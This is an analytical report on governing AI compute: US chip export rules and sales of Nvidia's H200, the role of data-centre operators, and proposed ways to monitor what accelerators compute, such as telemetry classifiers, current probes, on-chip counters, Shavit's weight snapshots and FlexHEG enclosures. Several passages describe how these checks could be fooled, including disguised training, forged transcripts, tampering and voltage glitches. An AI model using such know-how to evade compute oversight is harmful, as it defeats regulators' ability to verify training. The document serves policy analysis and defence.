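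The commerce ministry had made a similar complaint in June about an earlier American move to close chip loopholes (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The November warning carried more weight because it came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). China refines most of the world's rare earth metals and restricted exports of several during the 2025 trade dispute, so American manufacturers have reason to take such threats seriously.

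### The AI Overwatch Act and sales of the H200

Before the United States restricted remote access to chips, it had already made Nvidia's H200 easier for Chinese customers to buy. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the money. The following month, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the much faster B200 is not.

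Under the licences, a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and Nvidia may ship no more than half as much H200 computing power to China as it ships to American customers. Chinese buyers also have to show that they have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. That last condition is hard to enforce because American inspectors can't freely enter Chinese data centres to check who is logged in.

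The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in such sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and the act is now part of the December defence bill, though the text there may differ. The committee's version would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and give Congress 30 days to review licences for other advanced chips before those licences took effect. It would also let trusted American companies send chips to friendly countries without a licence if they met security standards.

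Congress reviews large arms sales in a similar way. Both chambers have to pass a resolution to block a sale, and the president can veto the resolution. Congress has never blocked a sale this way, which suggests that it would rarely stop a licence. The 30 days would still give opponents time to publicise a deal, and a Chinese buyer might prefer a supplier whose orders American politicians don't debate. The immediate effect on Nvidia would be small, because it now sells almost no data-centre chips in China.

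Making sales easier while making rentals stricter is hard to defend as a way of keeping control. If a Chinese company rents H200s in Malaysia, the operator can cut off its access the day after a rule changes, but the US government cannot cut off chips that the company owns in China. Critics of the remote-access rule could reasonably argue that the United States should therefore prefer renting, and that Chinese companies will otherwise buy more from Huawei.

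A good reply is that training produces a model the customer can keep, so closing the account achieves nothing once the customer has downloaded it. The case for allowing rentals is better when customers only run finished models, because they need the chips every day and lose the service as soon as the operator disconnects them. The 12 million limit is the same for both uses.

### How well operators can do the job

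A data-centre operator is in some ways the best company to regulate. It signs a contract with the person who wants to use the chips, sends the bills and decides how many machines to connect. It can refuse a customer before any computing starts, or end the service within minutes.

The operator also earns money from the customer. Eight B200s rent for about $50 an hour, so 1,000 of them in constant use bring in about $55 million a year. An operator that suspects its largest tenant is Chinese has a strong reason to accept a vague answer. A dishonest one could help the tenant set up companies in Singapore and Dubai and divide the contract between them. No seller or shipping company would notice, because the accelerators would still be at their recorded location.

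BIS has many operators to watch. Scher and Thiergart estimate that thousands of data centres are large enough to hold 760 H100s, though many have no AI chips. BIS can probably get useful cooperation from the five big American owners. Small neoclouds abroad are harder, because their owners may have no assets in the United States and their local courts may not enforce an American penalty.

Nvidia can help with these, since neoclouds that want more chips reportedly have to give it their customer lists. BIS could also require operators to report large customers, so it could see when one company rented 750 H100s from each of eight operators. No single operator can detect that pattern, and competing cloud companies won't compare customers to find it.

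The customer names and monthly spending in such reports would show a rival which start-ups were about to train a new model and how much they could afford. A foreign operator may also have promised its customers confidentiality, or local law may forbid it to share their details with another government. The exemption for American companies gives the operator another reason to be wary, because its customer list would go to a government that has just made it easier for its American competitors to expand.

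Operators could reveal less by reporting only customers above a certain size and giving only the owner's name, the number of chips and the dates. BIS could add up TPP without the customer's data or programs, but it would need to know more about the work itself to check a customer's claim to be running only a recommender system.

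## Monitoring what chips compute: on-chip metering and FlexHEG

The US remote-access rule of November 2026 has an exception for recommender systems, so applying it requires knowing whether a Chinese company is using rented accelerators to rank videos or to train a chatbot. The chips' location doesn't help, because they would be in the same racks either way. Laws that apply only to very large training runs raise a similar problem, since the same H100 can be used for a month to train one model or to run fifty.

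A data-centre operator can often tell what kind of job is running from records it already keeps, such as power use and network traffic. Chips could provide firmer evidence by counting their own operations and signing the totals. The most ambitious proposal, which is still only a design, would seal a separate processor in with each accelerator to check the instructions and data that pass through.

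### Telling training from other work

Training repeats a short cycle in which the chip runs the model on some text, works out how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. Running a finished model needs only the first step. Memory speed mostly limits the update step, so the chip's power use dips briefly during it. In a large cluster, all the chips also pause together to exchange gradients, which makes the whole site's power use rise and fall about once a second.

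Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and maintenance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, though the customers weren't trying to hide anything.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected when customers try to hide it. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings don't reveal the customer's code or data, and collecting them did not measurably slow the chips. Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Against the best disguises it had not seen before, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

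These readings help an operator check a tenant, because the operator controls the software that collects them. They are much less useful to a government checking the operator, because the operator could send false readings or replay old ones. The government would need a sensor that the operator can't tamper with.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current in five-second samples. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current during work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating. It caught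 all 188 sessions of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

| Method | Tested on | Result | Against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's built-in readings | nine kinds of GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% |
| Current probe with a classifier | one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra test |
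| Current probe compared with declared work | one H200 | all 188 hidden sessions | at least 99.9% of samples |
| Power meter for a whole site | simulated data | at least 96% of runs | at least 87% over a day |

The last row comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). A site meter is the easiest of these sensors to install, and it would need only two readings a second. But nobody has tested the method on a real data centre, and other workloads with a regular cycle can cause false alarms.

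Kimpson's test used a very small model on a single chip and depended on an honest recording of the declared work. Slipping about 90 seconds of training into a half-hour recording was enough to stop the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

Evading even an imperfect detector takes extra time or computing. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the site-meter study, the only disguise that worked well needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

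Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place, because some operations use far less energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated from tests on A100s that, in the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's nominal capacity.

### Counting operations on the chip

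A chip can count operations more directly. The H100 already has performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic to other chips. In a metering system, the chip would read its counter at the beginning and end of a period and sign the difference with its secret key. A regulator could then add up the signed totals. If each of 2,000 H100s ran at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed for 100 days, the sum would be:

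2,000 × 989 trillion × 0.30 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations

That is half the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The regulator would know that these chips alone could not have trained a model above the threshold in that period, but not whether they had trained one model, trained several or only answered users' questions.

Nvidia built the counters to help programmers find faults, and software can read them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that using them as they are would be the cheapest form of metering and the easiest to cheat. The paper also describes a design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and would stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion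 transistors. The real figure would probably be higher, because the blocks would also need protection against attackers who measure their power use to extract keys.

The H100's attestation feature can also sign a record of the software loaded onto the chip. A developer could use this record to show an auditor which program trained a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the feature worked only within a single server, though Nvidia had suggested it would extend the feature. The feature also can't show that the developer never ran a different program with it switched off.

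### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what a training run did without watching it continuously. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme relies on the fact that during training, each chip holds part of the model in its memory:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies that part of the model to the developer's storage.
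2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, and keeps it for inspectors.
3. The developer saves a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their hashes. For each one, the developer has to provide the transcript of the run that produced it.
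5. On a small cluster that both sides trust, they rerun a few short stretches of the training and check that the results match.

The inspectors can then use the transcript to check whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too many operations or forbidden data. The trusted cluster has no outside connection, so the developer's data stays inside and the inspectors learn only the result.

The main unsolved problem is that a developer who had broken the rules could try to forge a transcript, inventing a harmless training history that ends in the same parameters. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method for proving who trained a model, and Shavit leaves a secure version to future work. The firmware also can't easily distinguish training a model from simulating the weather, so some chips would have to be exempt until it can.

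Shavit cites Nvidia's mining limiter as a precedent for firmware that enforces a rule. Card owners got around the limiter, but unlike developers under Shavit's proposed scheme, they didn't face inspections for tampering.

### How many chips to inspect

A large run leaves evidence on thousands of chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. If they inspect a fraction p of all chips, and the run used n chips, then:

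chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators and secretly uses 4,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors check 100 chips, so p is 0.001:

1 − 0.999^4,000 ≈ 98%

If the run used only 500 chips, the same 100 inspections would have a 39% chance of catching it. The inspectors would have to check about 800 chips to get back to 98%.

The formula assumes independent sampling, where every chip has the same chance of inspection regardless of which others are inspected. If the company can guess which halls the inspectors will visit, it can run the forbidden job elsewhere. The inspectors also need a complete register of chips to choose from.

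The formula also assumes that every chip in the run has saved a snapshot. Shavit suggests each chip saving one every ten days on average. At that rate, about 95% of the chips would have saved at least one within a month, so this assumption hardly changes the result.

Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to make 771 inspections a year at a company with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations. Catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations would take only 60 inspections, but catching one the size of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 would take about 24,000. Monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. On the same assumptions, covering the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would take twice as many inspectors, which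 is still a small agency for such an important task.

### FlexHEG: a processor that checks the accelerator

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a design for accelerators that could prove facts about the computations they run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a series of reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The design's two main parts are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

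In the strongest version of FlexHEG, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the accelerator. The guarantee processor can therefore detect which other chips the accelerator is working with, which a simple counter can't. Guarantee processors on thousands of accelerators would exchange encrypted, signed records and combine them into one statement, for example that a certain model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The regulator wouldn't learn the exact number or anything about the model's design.

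The enclosure stops the owner from bypassing the processor or reading its keys. A simple one would just show damage if somebody opened it, which is enough where inspectors visit regularly. A stronger one would have sensors in its walls and erase the keys if it detected a break-in. It could also destroy the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

Cooling makes this difficult, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. Repairs are also a problem, because at the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about a 28% chance of needing at least one replacement in a year. Smaller enclosures would avoid opening a whole rack for one fault, but would take longer to design. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips.

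Encryption would take a modest amount of extra computing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends to other H100s in its server would take about 3% of its computing power, while encrypting what it sends over the slower connection to the wider network would take 0.5%. Encrypting all traffic to its own memory would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead.

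A data centre could get some of the same benefits without new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card could act as the guarantee processor, since it already handles traffic between servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes putting devices on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. These would save a hash of everything that went in or out. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and ask the operator to produce the original data and show which declared job it came from.

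If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Building a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The devices could not stop secret training inside the building, but they would make it hard to send the finished model out. Someone would still have to watch the doors, because a person could carry the model out on a portable drive.

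### What exists and what is still a design

Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 ways of governing chips by how ready they are for use. Some appear more than once because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | cloud records; recognising training by cooperative customers; site power meters; trade data | physical inspections | closing cloud accounts; export controls; licences based on reports; limits on chipmaking equipment |
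| Near term | recognising disguised training; customer identity checks; location checks by software; chip registers | signed reports using existing chip security | limits on the size of clusters; fuller control of chip production |
| Needs research | counting operations on the chip | signed proof of a whole workload; Shavit's transcripts; FlexHEG; signed reports that resist governments | off-switches in chips; remote shutdown; licences enforced by chips |
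| Speculative | none | training that starts only if several parties approve it | limits on links built into chips |

Ansari gives a time estimate only for mechanisms built into chips. These would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so if work began in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and they predate the probe and telemetry results. Those results strengthen the case for recognising disguised training in the near term, but do little to support counting operations.

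Products already on sale have counters, signing keys and firmware that the chip checks before running. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also reports how busy each accelerator is. But Ansari found that nobody had made a FlexHEG chip or tested one against physical attacks. The closest thing Petrie and Aarne mention is a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use but doesn't check its instructions, as a FlexHEG processor would.

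### Trade secrets and security holes

AI companies have good reason to dislike monitoring, since a rival could save months of work by learning how they trained a model. Hashes and trusted clusters remove much of this risk because the regulator never has to hold the data. The developer still has to store every transcript, and each saved version of a large model can take terabytes.

Probes raise a different privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have recovered the design of AI models from a chip's physical signals, so an auditor's sensor could be used to spy. A slower sensor would presumably reveal less and may still be good enough for auditing. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 readings.

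Any monitoring hardware also gives attackers a new target. A brief change in voltage at the right moment can make some chips accept unapproved firmware. Petrie and Aarne think national governments could probably break into the best existing enclosures. Ansari replies that the protection doesn't have to be perfect, because opening thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a government, and inspectors could find the damage later.

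That reply is convincing for chips that an owner attacks after delivery. It is weaker if somebody hides a flaw in the design, because every chip would then have that flaw. FlexHEG would use a published design, so that other countries could take random chips apart and check that they match it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority.

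### Misuse by governments

A system that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop one that a government merely dislikes. For example, FlexHEG's processors could be set to block the accelerator unless they received new firmware every three months. Whoever approved the firmware could then shut down a foreign company's data centre by withholding an update.

Petrie and colleagues would let the parties choose who controls the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments that must agree. Shared control suits a treaty between rivals, since neither the United States nor China could change the rules alone. It protects people inside one country much less, because a single government may be able to pressure everyone who shares control. A system that can report on a chip's work but can't stop it is safer there, and regulators would lose little because they can order a domestic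 data centre to close.

### Training, running models and old chips

Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from running it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at problems, which looks like ordinary use. A monitoring system that detected only updates to the model would have missed about 80% of the computing used to train INTELLECT-2.

It could still have found the machines doing the updates, and network records could have led from them to the other machines. A count of all operations would include both groups, but also the computing a company ordinarily uses to serve customers. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which computing counts before a chip can report it. Fine-tuning makes this harder, because adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it.

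The strongest practical objection to FlexHEG is the time it would take to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for leading models. Even if Nvidia had begun in April 2025, the change would have taken until about the end of 2028 at the earliest, and possibly until 2033. Probes, site meters and network devices reveal less but can cover old chips much sooner, so they are the better place to start.

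### Why monitoring needs a data centre

A secure enclosure is economical only if the chip it protects is expensive. Petrie and Aarne suggest that companies might normally accept a 1% to 2% increase in cost, which is $250 to $500 for a $25,000 H100. The same amount would add 34% to 68% to the price of an average gaming card. Gamers also open their computers to clean fans and change parts, which could falsely trigger a tamper sensor.

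Inspectors would have to visit private homes to check gaming cards. Accelerators, however, are concentrated in a few buildings, and their owners could also send servers to an inspection site. Using a current probe also requires physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

Devices that record hashes of network traffic are similarly designed for a guarded building where all traffic leaves through known cables. A home is unguarded, and its internet connection also carries the family's messages and medical records. Using these devices there to look for AI training would greatly intrude on the family's privacy and yield very little information.

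Software readings are the only method here that is technically feasible on gaming cards, and Rahman and Tajdari included the RTX 5080 and 5090 in their tests. But a card's owner controls the software and can change the readings. Their classifier also misclassified about 3% of other work as training, so false alarms would probably be an even bigger problem than with location checks.

Shavit leaves personal computers out on ethical grounds as well, because enforcing rules on them would mean watching what individuals do at home. That objection doesn't apply to a company with 10,000 RTX 5090Ds in a server hall. A regulator could put a meter on the hall's power supply and devices on its network cables, whatever chips were inside.
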